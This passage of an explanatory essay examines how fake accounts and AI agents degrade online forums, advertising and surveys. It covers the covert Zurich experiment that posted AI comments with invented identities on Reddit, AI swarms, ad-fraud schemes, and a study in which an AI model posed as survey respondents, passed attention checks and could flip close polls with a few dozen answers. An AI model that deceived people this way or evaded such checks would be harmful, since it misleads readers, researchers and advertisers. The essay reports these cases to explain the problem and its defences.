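Akerlof therefore counted the honest trade that never happens as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

### A forum that empties

Conversation takes time and attention. If people can't tell real strangers from fake ones, they give all strangers the same reduced attention, including someone who has just spent twenty minutes on a careful answer. The people with the most to offer lose the most from this, and they can probably find better company elsewhere.

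In this invented example, a forum has 400 real members in four groups of 100, whose replies are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 points to whoever receives them. Replies from fake accounts are worth nothing, and every account replies equally often. Members stay only if the average reply they receive is worth at least 60% as much as a reply they write. Without fake accounts, the average is 7 points and everyone stays. With 60 fake accounts, it is 6.09, still enough for the top group, who need 6. With 70, the top group leaves but the others stay. With 80, all four groups leave, one after another.

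| Real members | Fake accounts | Fake share | Average reply | Next to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 17% | 5.83 | 10-point group, who need 6.00 |
| 300 | 80 | 21% | 4.74 | 8-point group, who need 4.80 |
| 200 | 80 | 29% | 3.57 | 6-point group, who need 3.60 |
| 100 | 80 | 44% | 2.22 | 4-point group, who need 2.40 |

Taking part is no longer worthwhile for the top group once just over 14% of accounts are fake. As real people then leave, the fake share can keep rising even if the operator adds no more accounts. The tipping point depends heavily on how much members will tolerate. If they settled for half the value of their own replies, all of them would stay with up to 160 fakes, or 29% of accounts, but the 161st would empty the forum.

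Small forums are cheap to ruin with fake accounts. At about 30 cents a month each, roughly the earlier estimate for a Facebook account, 80 fakes would cost $24 a month. A forum with 40,000 members would need 8,000 fakes for the same effect, at a cost of $2,400 a month.

Real forums are less fragile than this one, because members get to know each other. One commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) has no doubt that the other members of their small Reddit group, about one faction in a 15-year-old video game, are human. In such groups, readers mainly discount posts by newcomers. A fake account's reply may still be worth something if it makes an argument, because readers can judge that on its merits, but it is worth much less if it relies on experience the writer never had.

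### Five minutes with a stranger

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to study whether people can tell a program from a person. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The 126 students and 158 online workers who took part completed 1,023 games.

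Judges trying to tell a chatbot from a real person picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like a shy young internet user. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same persona, 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1. The judges were not choosing at random, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time.

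Most judges made small talk, which rarely helped. Saying something strange worked better, but few tried it. Judges who knew a lot about AI or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably at least as convincing. Forum users have a harder task than these judges, who knew that exactly one of their two partners was a program.

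### The r/changemyview experiment

A team from the University of Zurich tried something similar on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. On r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted AI-written comments there from its accounts without disclosing that AI had written them.

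The abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, AI models saw only the post. In the second, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. In the third, a model trained on past successful comments wrote the replies. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

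| Condition | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Guessed personal details | 18% |
| Post only | 17% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

The guessed details made almost no difference, and the model trained to match the community did worst. The human figure includes many casual comments, which favors the AI, but the two best conditions also beat about 98% of individual users who commented regularly. A bigger problem is that the team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete discussions that hadn't persuaded them, the rates are too high. A delta also takes little effort to give and doesn't show that the person still held the new view a week later.

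The team reported that no user ever said they suspected AI had written the comments. But Reddit's software eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a 404 Media report reposted by Administrata. Reddit's filters can use an account's behavior as well as its text, which may explain how they caught accounts that readers had missed.

The comments often used invented identities and experiences. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account writing as a male survivor of statutory rape and another as a Black man criticizing Black Lives Matter.

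The researchers told the moderators about the study on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the community on April 26. The moderators objected that the team had broken a rule against AI comments, deceived people without their consent and never asked the community first. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum instead. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." The researchers apologized for breaking the rule but argued that the study was important and that disclosure would have made it impossible.

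The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, Retraction Watch reported. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media, prepared formal legal demands. The team then decided not to publish, The Decoder reported, and the ethics committee recommended stricter review and coordination with online communities in future.

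Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. This is the lemons problem, and researchers may have made it worse there by revealing the fake accounts.

### Real people dismissed as bots

Whenever a judge in Jones and Bergen's game picked GPT-4.5 as the human, the judge also mistook a real person for a bot. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes an earlier online game in which players talked to a single partner. They recognized 60% of the bots but mistook 27% of the humans for bots.

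Errors in spotting fakes matter most where fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are fake, and readers recognize 60% of the fakes but also mistake 27% of the humans for fakes. They would accuse 60 fakes and 243 people, so about four out of five accused accounts would be human. Readers who know that fakes are rare would probably accuse fewer people.

Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, examined 1.18 million checks that the public ran between 2020 and 2023 on Botometer, a service that scores how automated a Twitter account looks. The accounts checked were typically older than average (a median of 1,418 days against 728) and had about four times as many followers. Only 4.4% were less than about a month old, half the usual share. This may be because people come across established accounts more often, but suspicion still tends to fall on the most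 visible contributors.

These suspicions had some basis. Of the 801 accounts that at least five people checked for bot activity on the same day, Twitter later suspended 22%, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. But accounts that mostly replied to others, typically in long arguments, had the lowest bot scores of any group that Elmas classified by behavior. Elmas suggests that when many people check a combative opponent, the opponent is usually human. Earlier research that Elmas cites found that people increasingly use "bot" as an insult to discredit others in political arguments.

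The mere possibility that someone used AI can make people doubt each other. *PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI writing aid for volunteers who offer mental health support online. In interviews, participants expected that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt comments written entirely by people.

### How many accounts are fake?

*Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) reports that bots make up 43% of accounts and 52% of posts in a set of Twitter accounts already labelled as bots or humans. These shares depend on how the set was assembled, so they aren't estimates for the whole platform.

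Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, counted 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". The number of active ones has fallen since early 2022, but this decline is weak evidence about impostors. Most of the bots counted are openly automated helpers, and an account needed ten votes to be included, so the count would miss any bot that fooled everyone.

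Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reported that, by Reddit's own figures, its updated AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. That count may include spam people wrote by hand, and it doesn't show how much spam Reddit misses.

The most convincing fakes are the hardest to count, and these figures don't show whether any real platform is near the hypothetical forum's 14%, or whether 14% would matter on one.

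### Swarms and their audiences

The Zurich accounts worked separately, but AI personas could also work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns about large groups of AI personas that remember past conversations, share a goal and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of them. Older bot networks often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time, but these personas could vary their words and timing.

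Their main concern is false agreement, because people often adopt a view when many others seem to have reached it independently. A crowd's average judgment can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently. One operator running a thousand personas would in effect be carrying out a Sybil attack, using fake identities to mislead readers about what other people think.

The same article contains some of the best evidence for doubting the effect. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation depended on human workers, which limited its scale and how quickly it could adapt, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. AI removes the dependence on human workers, but it doesn't automatically provide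 an audience, which the Russian accounts mostly lacked.

Every poster in the Zurich experiment had asked for counterarguments, yet its results imply only around 70 deltas among the 478 posts, if the three conditions were about equal in size. The same accounts would probably have persuaded a smaller share of people who hadn't invited a debate. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, calls the full capabilities of such swarms "emerging rather than entrenched". Fake crowds could still damage a platform without changing anyone's politics, since people may leave because they no longer believe other users are real.

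### Why a platform might keep its fakes

Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the activity figures on which a platform's revenue depends. Users who don't notice the fakes can't punish the platform by leaving. Removing fake accounts also costs money, and the platform removes some real customers by mistake.

Suppose a platform has 100 million real users and 10 million fakes, and earns $10 a year in advertising from each account because advertisers can't tell them apart. Its detector finds 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real users. Purging the flagged accounts removes 8 million fakes and 1 million real users, which cuts revenue by $90 million a year. The purge breaks even only if it keeps 9 million real users from leaving. These invented numbers show why a platform might delay a purge. A purge loses money while few people are leaving, but if the platform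 waits until many are, its best contributors may already have gone.

Elmas notes that X inadvertently paid bot farms by sharing advertising revenue with accounts that attracted a lot of engagement.

Reddit's two main businesses depend on its conversation being human. It earned $847 million of its $895 million revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), and reportedly receives $60 million a year from Google for the use of its posts. But Reddit's reputation for human conversation also attracts impostors. The site is one of the sources that AI chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so a planted recommendation there can reach people who never visit it. Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents buys enough votes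 to lift a post into the range that chatbots quote.

Reddit responded in 2026 by adding a check only for accounts it suspects of being automated. This spares most real users the trouble, but an account convincing enough to avoid suspicion never has to pass the check.

Digg, a once-popular site where users share and vote on links, closed about two months after reopening to the public. Its founder had bought back the name in 2025, and the new version opened on January 14, 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Spammers arrived within hours because links from Digg still carried weight in Google's search results. In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*, chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but could no longer trust the votes and comments. He described this as a problem for the whole internet,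 not just Digg.

The letter also cites the difficulty of drawing people away from established platforms, so bots alone may not have closed Digg. The two problems make each other worse. A new site has few real members, so a number of fakes that would go unnoticed on Reddit can be a large share of its accounts, and the people it most needs to attract already have other platforms to use.

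## How do fake viewers take money from advertisers?

Advertisers pay websites for each view or click, so someone who owns a website and controls fake visitors to it can collect that money without anyone seeing the ad. This is a more direct way to earn money than running fake forum accounts, which have to influence somebody before they are worth anything to their operator.

The industry's term for this is invalid traffic, meaning ad views or clicks that do not come from a person with a real chance of interest. The term covers more than fraud. Google's *Invalid clicks*, for example, includes accidental clicks caused by a badly placed ad. According to PPC Land's *Invalid traffic*, the Media Rating Council, which audits audience measurement in the United States, divides invalid traffic into "general" and "sophisticated". Measurement firms can catch the general kind with routine checks, such as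 a list of known crawlers, which are programs that copy or index web pages. The sophisticated kind takes more analysis to find. It includes bots posing as people, hijacked home devices, and click farms, which are organized groups of people who click on ads.

### From the advertiser to the website

When someone opens a web page with room for an ad, the site's owner, or publisher, offers the space through a selling platform. Buying platforms bid for it on behalf of advertisers, and the winning advertiser's ad appears a moment later. The advertiser pays the publisher through both platforms, and each platform keeps a share.

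The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade group, measures these shares in its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which covers $160 million that 66 advertisers spent on automated ad buying in the first quarter of 2026. A thousand views cost $3.58 on the open market, and fees took 25.9% of spending across all markets. At those rates, the platforms keep 93 cents and the publisher gets $2.65. Advertisers pay agency fees on top of the $3.58.

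### Where an AI agent is worth its cost

The table compares two ways of faking a visitor. One is a simple script that loads pages and repeats fixed steps, at an assumed cost of 10 cents per thousand attempts. The other is an AI agent that reads each page, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Its token counts come from agents that researchers tested on login pages in 2026, with 6,600 tokens for a view or click and 78,000 for filling in a form.

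The payment for a view is the ANA-based figure above, but the other payments and the shares accepted as genuine are invented. A sales lead is a possible customer's contact details. In this example, the advertiser checks each lead by texting a code to an American phone number. Passing this check costs either impersonator 26 cents, the average price in the Cambridge index.

| Event | Payment per 1,000 accepted | Script: accepted | Script: profit per 1,000 attempts | Agent: accepted | Agent: profit per 1,000 attempts |
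|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | $2.65 | 40% | $0.96 | 80% | −$4.48 |
| Click | $200 | 5% | $9.90 | 50% | $93.40 |
| Sign-up | $1,000 | 2% | $19.90 | 30% | $222 |
| Sales lead | $10,000 | 1% | −$160 | 10% | $662 |

The agent loses money on views even if the advertiser accepts all of them, because it spends $6.60 to earn $2.65. Putting more ads on each page helps, but with four per page the agent would still make only $1.88, less than the script's $4.14. Clicks, sign-ups and leads pay so much more than the tokens cost that getting more of them accepted matters more than keeping costs low.

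The agent also competes with human workers. At 18 cents an hour, the wage implied by reCAPTCHA solving in 2021, someone who spends 20 seconds on each page costs $1 per thousand visits. A click farm would therefore supply clicks more cheaply than the agent if advertisers accepted its clicks as often as the agent's. The agent's advantage is probably greatest with leads, where a salesperson may write back and expect a sensible reply.

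*We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google had cut advertisers' exposure to invalid leads by an average of 30% so far that year. The announcement doesn't give the number of invalid leads before or after the cut.

### Methbot and 3ve

Two American criminal cases show how the business worked before AI agents. Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian, ran a scheme known as Methbot from September 2014 to December 2016. His company posed as an advertising network, and other networks paid it to place ads on websites. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, he instead rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, which he passed off as pages of more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

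Both the websites and their visitors were fake. The visitors were Zhukov's programs, which simulated mouse movements, paused videos partway through and got past CAPTCHAs. He also leased over 765,000 network addresses and registered them in the names of major American internet providers, so that his servers looked like home computers. Businesses paid more than $7 million for the views, and Zhukov kept over $4.8 million of it. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

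The payments come to about $130 per server per month, which had to cover the server, its addresses and the programmers. The operators of the second scheme, 3ve, avoided most of these costs by using other people's computers. The same office's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* describes more than 1.7 million computers infected with malware that loaded ads in hidden browsers. Businesses paid over $29 million for these views between December 2015 and October 2018, or roughly 50 cents per computer per month. Few people could profitably buy and run a computer for that amount, but 3ve's victims paid for the equipment and electricity.

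Two of the three men charged over 3ve pleaded guilty, and the third was still at large in May 2022. By then Switzerland had handed over $15.1 million of the proceeds, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*.

### Ads shown to bots that didn't hide

Methbot and 3ve put great effort into looking human. In March 2025, the research firm Adalytics reported in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* that advertising platforms had also served ads to bots that made no such effort. The report draws on more than seven years of browsing records from three bots that together visited over two million websites. The bots collected pages for purposes such as academic research and security, not to earn advertising money. One identifies itself as a bot and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013.

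Ads from thousands of brands still reached these bots, including US Navy ads that referenced a paid bot-avoidance service. Google served ads for the government's health insurance site to bots running in its own data centers. A tool from the verification firm Integral Ad Science (IAS) labelled 17% of page visits by declared bots as human, and 77% of those by undeclared bots. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who reviewed the findings, compared a declared bot to "a person-shaped sock puppet" holding up a sign that says what it is, according to PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals*.

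In *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), the Media Rating Council objected to several of Adalytics' inferences. The Council requires accredited firms to remove known bots from the count after an ad has run, but doesn't require anyone to withhold the ad. It discourages careless blocking, because a bot's operator can learn from a refusal how the filter works. Verification firms only advise, and the buying and selling platforms decide whether to show an ad. The Council also pointed out that it had never audited the IAS tool.

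This is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it doesn't settle whether advertisers paid, and the Council doesn't examine billing. Adalytics says some of its clients' records and invoices suggested they had paid for views by declared bots, but AdExchanger's *Adalytics* said it was unclear whether the affected advertisers in general had been charged. They probably paid for the filtering either way, since verification firms charge a portion of the ad price for it. The evidence that platforms served the ads is much stronger than the evidence of what advertisers paid for them.

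AdExchanger also interviewed more than a dozen people in the industry for *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics*, and all agreed that bots like these are among the easiest to spot. In some cases a verification firm had correctly identified the bot, but nobody acted on the result and the ad still appeared, so more accurate detection would not have helped.

### Why estimates of the loss differ so widely

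Adalytics quotes several older estimates, including forecasts by the trade group World Federation of Advertisers and the market research firm Juniper Research. *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites experts whose guesses for 2017 differ by a factor of ten. The ANA has also published very different figures, including $26.8 billion in its August 2025 announcement and 0.1% in Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026).

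| Estimate | Produced by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $6.3 billion, 2015 | ANA and White Ops | Worldwide projection from 181 campaigns |
| $6.5–$65 billion, 2017 | Experts cited by Crowell & Moring | Suspected theft out of $209 billion spent |
| About $19 billion, 2019 | Juniper Research | $51 million a day |
| $100 billion, 2023 | Juniper Research | Forecast |
| Over $50 billion, 2025 | World Federation of Advertisers | Forecast from earlier trends |
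| $26.8 billion a year, 2025 | ANA | Value lost to all "inefficiencies" |
| 0.1% of spending, second quarter of 2026 | ANA | Invalid traffic measured in participants' records |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The ANA's $26.8 billion covers much more than bots. In its benchmark for early 2026, spending on ads that nobody had a chance to see was 13.3% of the total, while invalid traffic was only 0.2%.

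The choice of campaigns matters at least as much. The ANA's participants monitor their spending closely, so their losses are probably below average. Even so, in the second quarter of 2026, the less efficient half of these advertisers spent 22.7% of their money on ads they couldn't measure. If a tenth of those views were fake, that half would lose over 2% of its spending, more than twenty times the reported rate.

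The verification firm DoubleVerify has published both very low and very high figures for ad fraud. PPC Land reports that the firm found a fraud rate of 0.6% in North America on the campaigns it tracked, and another PPC Land article, *DoubleVerify*, reports large declines over the previous year. But DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot?* (2025) reports that AI bots made up to 15% of all clicks in "unprotected" media. DataCenterNews reported that the company had also found bots behind 34% of views in one streaming-television campaign and 25% in another. Both kinds of figure help DoubleVerify sell its product, since advertisers may take the low ones as a sign that protection works and the high ones as a sign that they need it. Fraudsters also have more reason to fake clicks than views, so the fraud rate for one is a poor guide to the rate for the other.

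Estimates can also be too high because they count ad space offered for sale as if it had been sold. In July 2026 the security company HUMAN disrupted NewsJunkie, a streaming-television scheme that sent up to two billion requests for ads a day. At $3.58 per thousand, these would have brought in $7 million a day, but only if advertisers had bought every one. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* repeats a figure of $3 million to $5 million a day for the ads Methbot sold, which may be too high for a similar reason. At that rate, Methbot would have passed the $7 million in the court case within three days, and it ran for more than two years.

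Court figures have the opposite weakness, because they leave out payments that prosecutors couldn't document. Every measurement also misses undetected schemes. The true loss could well be billions of dollars a year, but prosecutors in the two cases documented about $36 million over four years, and the forecasts of $50 billion or more rest on little measured evidence.

### Who bears the loss

Advertisers pay for fake views first, but they can pass some of the loss on by bidding less. If a thousand real views are worth v to an advertiser who expects a fraction f of all views to be fake, the most it will pay for a thousand is

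v × (1 − f).

Suppose a thousand real views are worth $5 to advertisers and a fifth of views are fake. Advertisers lower their bids to $4, and after fees the publisher's income falls from $3.71 to $2.96 per thousand views. A newspaper whose readers are all human loses 20% of its income because advertisers can't tell the newspaper from the other sites. Advertisers get what they pay for on average, and lose money only if they underestimate the number of fake views.

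This is Akerlof's lemons problem again, although advertisers can do more about it than used-car buyers can, because they can make private deals with publishers they trust. Views bought in private marketplaces cost $7.77 per thousand in the ANA's figures, more than twice the open-market price. Some of that premium may be for trust, but better sites and larger ad formats would also raise the price. DoubleVerify's two streaming-television campaigns were also direct deals, so buying directly doesn't guarantee real viewers.

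Prices don't yet show whether advertisers are bidding less because of bots. Rijo writes that agencies report paying 20% more for views while automated visits fill their lists of people to target. In the ANA's data, however, the median price per thousand views fell from $5.55 in the last quarter of 2025 to about $4.42 in the first quarter of 2026. Seasonal changes in advertising demand could easily hide the effect of fraud.

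Platforms that take a percentage of spending earn as much from a fake view as from a real one, unless they have to give the money back. On the open-market figures above, they lose 93 cents in fees for every thousand fake views they refuse to sell. This weakens their reason to look for fraud, although refunds and lost customers cost them money too. Google says it doesn't charge for invalid traffic and gives a credit if it finds some later, "where appropriate and possible". In November 2026 it began showing advertisers the amounts saved and credited.

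Publishers get no such credit. According to PPC Land, they lose the income from invalid views, and Google may limit the ads on their sites, typically for about 30 days, while it evaluates their traffic. This can happen even to honest publishers that did nothing to attract the invalid traffic.

Fake clicks can also lead an advertiser to waste future spending. Many advertisers let software raise their bids on sites that seem to bring in customers. If fake visitors to a site fill in forms, the software buys more ads there.

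### When a real customer sends a program

The fake viewers described so far are worthless to advertisers because no customer is behind them, but an AI agent may be acting for a real customer. In a test described by DoubleVerify, a researcher asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to find and buy body lotion. Comet reported dozens of clicks and searches as it chose a lotion and worked through the checkout. DoubleVerify acknowledged that such clicks may have business value, even if nobody is looking at the screen.

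Suppose an agent clicks on ten ads for every purchase it makes, and the shop earns $20 on the sale. Each click is then worth $2 on average, so shops that pay 50 cents per click profit from this agent. A click-farm worker is human, but their clicks are worth nothing to the shops. Whether a visitor is human used to be a fairly good guide to whether it might buy something, but it is wrong in both of these cases.

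Current definitions of invalid traffic don't deal well with AI agents that shop for people. Google defines invalid clicks as those that don't represent a genuine interest in the business, and gives clicks from automated tools as an example. The lotion buyer's agent is an automated tool, but its clicks arguably do represent genuine interest. DoubleVerify classifies AI activity as general invalid traffic if it is declared and as sophisticated invalid traffic if it is concealed. These categories don't distinguish an agent shopping for someone from a crawler that will never buy anything.

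The Media Rating Council has not settled how to recognize AI visits that involve a real person. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement*, published in July 2026, lists this issue, called "agentic validity", as a grey area. The council expects to complete new standards in phases into early 2027. Advertisers may be paying for some clicks from these visits without knowing it. The software company Search Atlas has warned that clicks by OpenAI's Atlas browser look like a person's, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Atlas browser could drain ad budgets by mimicking human clicks*.

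Paying for an ad view by an AI agent is harder to justify than paying for a click. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested AI agents on a copy of a news site filled with different kinds of ads. The agents never scrolled past the second screenful, ignored ads whose appeal was purely visual, and clicked on banners only if they had labels that software could read. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025), which looks at hotel and travel bookings, likewise describes agents as prioritizing facts such as price and availability. A perfume company therefore gets nothing from showing such an agent a beautiful photograph, though a hotel with a low price might get a booking.

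The AdExchanger opinion piece *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* argues that the term "invalid traffic" no longer fits agents that act for real people. MediaPost's *IAB Opens AI Bot Guidance For New Web Rules* quotes a consultant who calls blanket bot-blocking "no longer a useful strategy". They have a point, but some supporters of new rules have a financial interest in them, because companies that sell advertising space would earn more if views by agents counted.

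The amounts are probably small for now. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, but agents and AI browsers were still a tiny part of it, according to HUMAN's figures in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). Rijo reports that automated requests made up 57.4% of all requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network by June 2026, but these include crawlers of every kind.

### Paying only for sales

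An advertiser that pays only when somebody buys doesn't need to know whether a person or a program clicked. A shop that sells a $50 kettle and pays a 10% commission has little to fear from a fake buyer, who would have to spend $50 to earn $5. The buyer could still return the kettle after collecting the commission, so the shop has to withhold the commission until the return period ends.

Cheats can get around this by claiming credit for real sales. Shops usually decide who earned a commission by checking the customer's browser for a cookie left by a referring site. In cookie stuffing, a cheat plants cookies in the browsers of people who never clicked the cheat's link. If 1,000 customers buy a kettle in a week and 100 of them have the cheat's cookie, then at $5 a sale the shop owes the cheat $500 for customers it would have had anyway. An honest reviewer who did send some of those customers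 may lose the commission to the cheat. The customers are all real, so a test for humans wouldn't catch this.

Payment per sale also moves risk to the publisher, who earns nothing if the shop's prices are too high or its checkout doesn't work. It works better for kettles than for cars, because a carmaker may advertise for years to someone who eventually buys from a dealer, and no cookie will show which newspaper should get the commission.

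## Can online polls and surveys still be trusted?

Online surveys commonly pay a dollar or two for a few minutes' work, and the researcher usually can't check whether the answers are true or whether a person gave them. A shop can hold back a commission until the return period ends, but a researcher has no sale to wait for before paying.

### Volunteers and random samples

Many online polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys for small payments. The main alternative is a probability sample, for which the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a country's postal addresses. According to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), this difference matters for fraud because nobody can volunteer for a random sample, while someone who joins an opt-in panel can earn more by taking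 more surveys.

Surveys pay well by the standards of online piecework. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. A worker solving reCAPTCHAs in 2021, at an implied 18 cents an hour, would have needed almost seven hours to earn $1.25.

People were cheating on surveys long before AI agents could. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a test of workers with a poor record on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for online piecework. Researchers showed them pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Those workers were probably people in India rather than bots.

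These respondents also said yes more often than no, as people may do to qualify for more studies, so their false answers don't cancel out. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that such answers can move approval ratings by several percentage points. The effect is worst for rare opinions. In one opt-in poll, 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the statement to a probability sample, only 3% of young Americans did, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. If the true figure is 3% and every bogus respondent agrees, about 18% of the "young" respondents must be bogus to produce the 20%. Pew usually finds 4–7% in a whole opt-in poll, so either the bogus respondents mostly claimed to be young, or something else also raised the figure.

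Researchers try to catch such people with attention checks, questions that anyone reading carefully will get right. They may tell respondents to select "disagree" on the third line, or ask whether they have a license to operate a nuclear submarine.

### An AI respondent that passed the checks

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI model could pass almost all of these checks. Westwood gave OpenAI's o4-mini a new persona for each trial, with an age, education, income and home state, and had it keep track of its earlier answers. It faced 20 attention checks 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Press accounts sometimes mistakenly apply this rate to 43,000 tests, which is roughly the total number of answers in the study, most of them unrelated to attention checks.

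One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi. The model typed 17 every time. Its answers were also consistent with one another. Personas with higher incomes reported higher rents, and an 88-year-old persona with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events. The model was less convincing in places. For example, it named 75% of state capitals correctly, which is more than most Americans could.

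The 99.8% figure covers only the model's answers, not its behavior on a survey site. To save time, Westwood had the model produce most of its answers without entering them on a survey page, though it also completed a survey on the platform Qualtrics as a demonstration. A company that watches how respondents type might have caught an agent even if its answers were perfect.

Each survey cost about 5 cents in model fees. If a survey pays $1.50, the operator keeps $1.45, or about 97%, before paying for accounts and losing some of them to detection.

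Such an agent could also mislead researchers without anyone intending it to. Westwood used the agent to repeat an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. The agent guessed the purpose of the experiment in more than 84% of trials and gave the answers the hypothesis predicted. Its support for an attack was 34 percentage points higher when the target was a non-democracy, compared with about 9 points higher among people in an earlier study. If a tenth of a sample were agents like this one, a 9-point effect would appear as 11.5 points, and the researchers would have little reason to doubt a result they had expected.

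AI models may distort opinion polls in a similar way. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that openly artificial respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. If covert AI agents do the same, they could make a country look more divided than it is.

### Could 52 fake answers change a poll?

Westwood also calculated how many fake answers it would have taken to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough.

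The arithmetic is simple. In a poll of n people, a lead of m (as a fraction of the sample) is a lead of m × n people, so k extra answers for the trailing candidate reverse it when

k > m × n.

With 1,599 respondents, 10 fake answers reverse a lead of about 0.6 percentage points, and 52 reverse a lead of about 3.3 points. These numbers are small because the race was close. A 10-point lead would take 160 fake answers to reverse. Weighting also changes the number needed, because pollsters count respondents from underrepresented groups as more than one person.

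Westwood adds that 55 to 97 fake answers would have pushed the new lead beyond the margin of error. This range seems to be based on the margin for one candidate's share, which is about 2.5 points in a poll of this size before weighting. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as large. To exceed that margin, the attacker would need roughly 90 to 130 fake answers, still a small part of the sample.

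Polling averages are also vulnerable in a close race. In Westwood's simulation, an attacker added fewer than 30 answers to each sample of 1,500 in five of ten polls. That shifts each of the five by up to 2 points and the ten-poll average by up to 1 point, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

None of this shows that anyone could get the answers into a poll. Westwood notes that an attacker would have to create panel accounts and have the pollster select them, and that polls based on random postal addresses are probably immune. Suppose an opt-in panel has 100,000 real members and invites people at random. To get 10 to 52 fake respondents alongside 1,599 real ones, an attacker would need about 630 to 3,250 accounts. If the panel asked only for an American phone number, the verification codes would cost $160 to $850 at the Cambridge index's average price of 26 cents each.

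### Nine agents take one survey

An agent that anyone can install is more of a threat than a 5-cent agent that someone has to build. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ready-made combinations of AI model and browser software early in 2026. Each combination completed the same survey 40 times. The researchers had paid people £0.75 (about $1) to take it.

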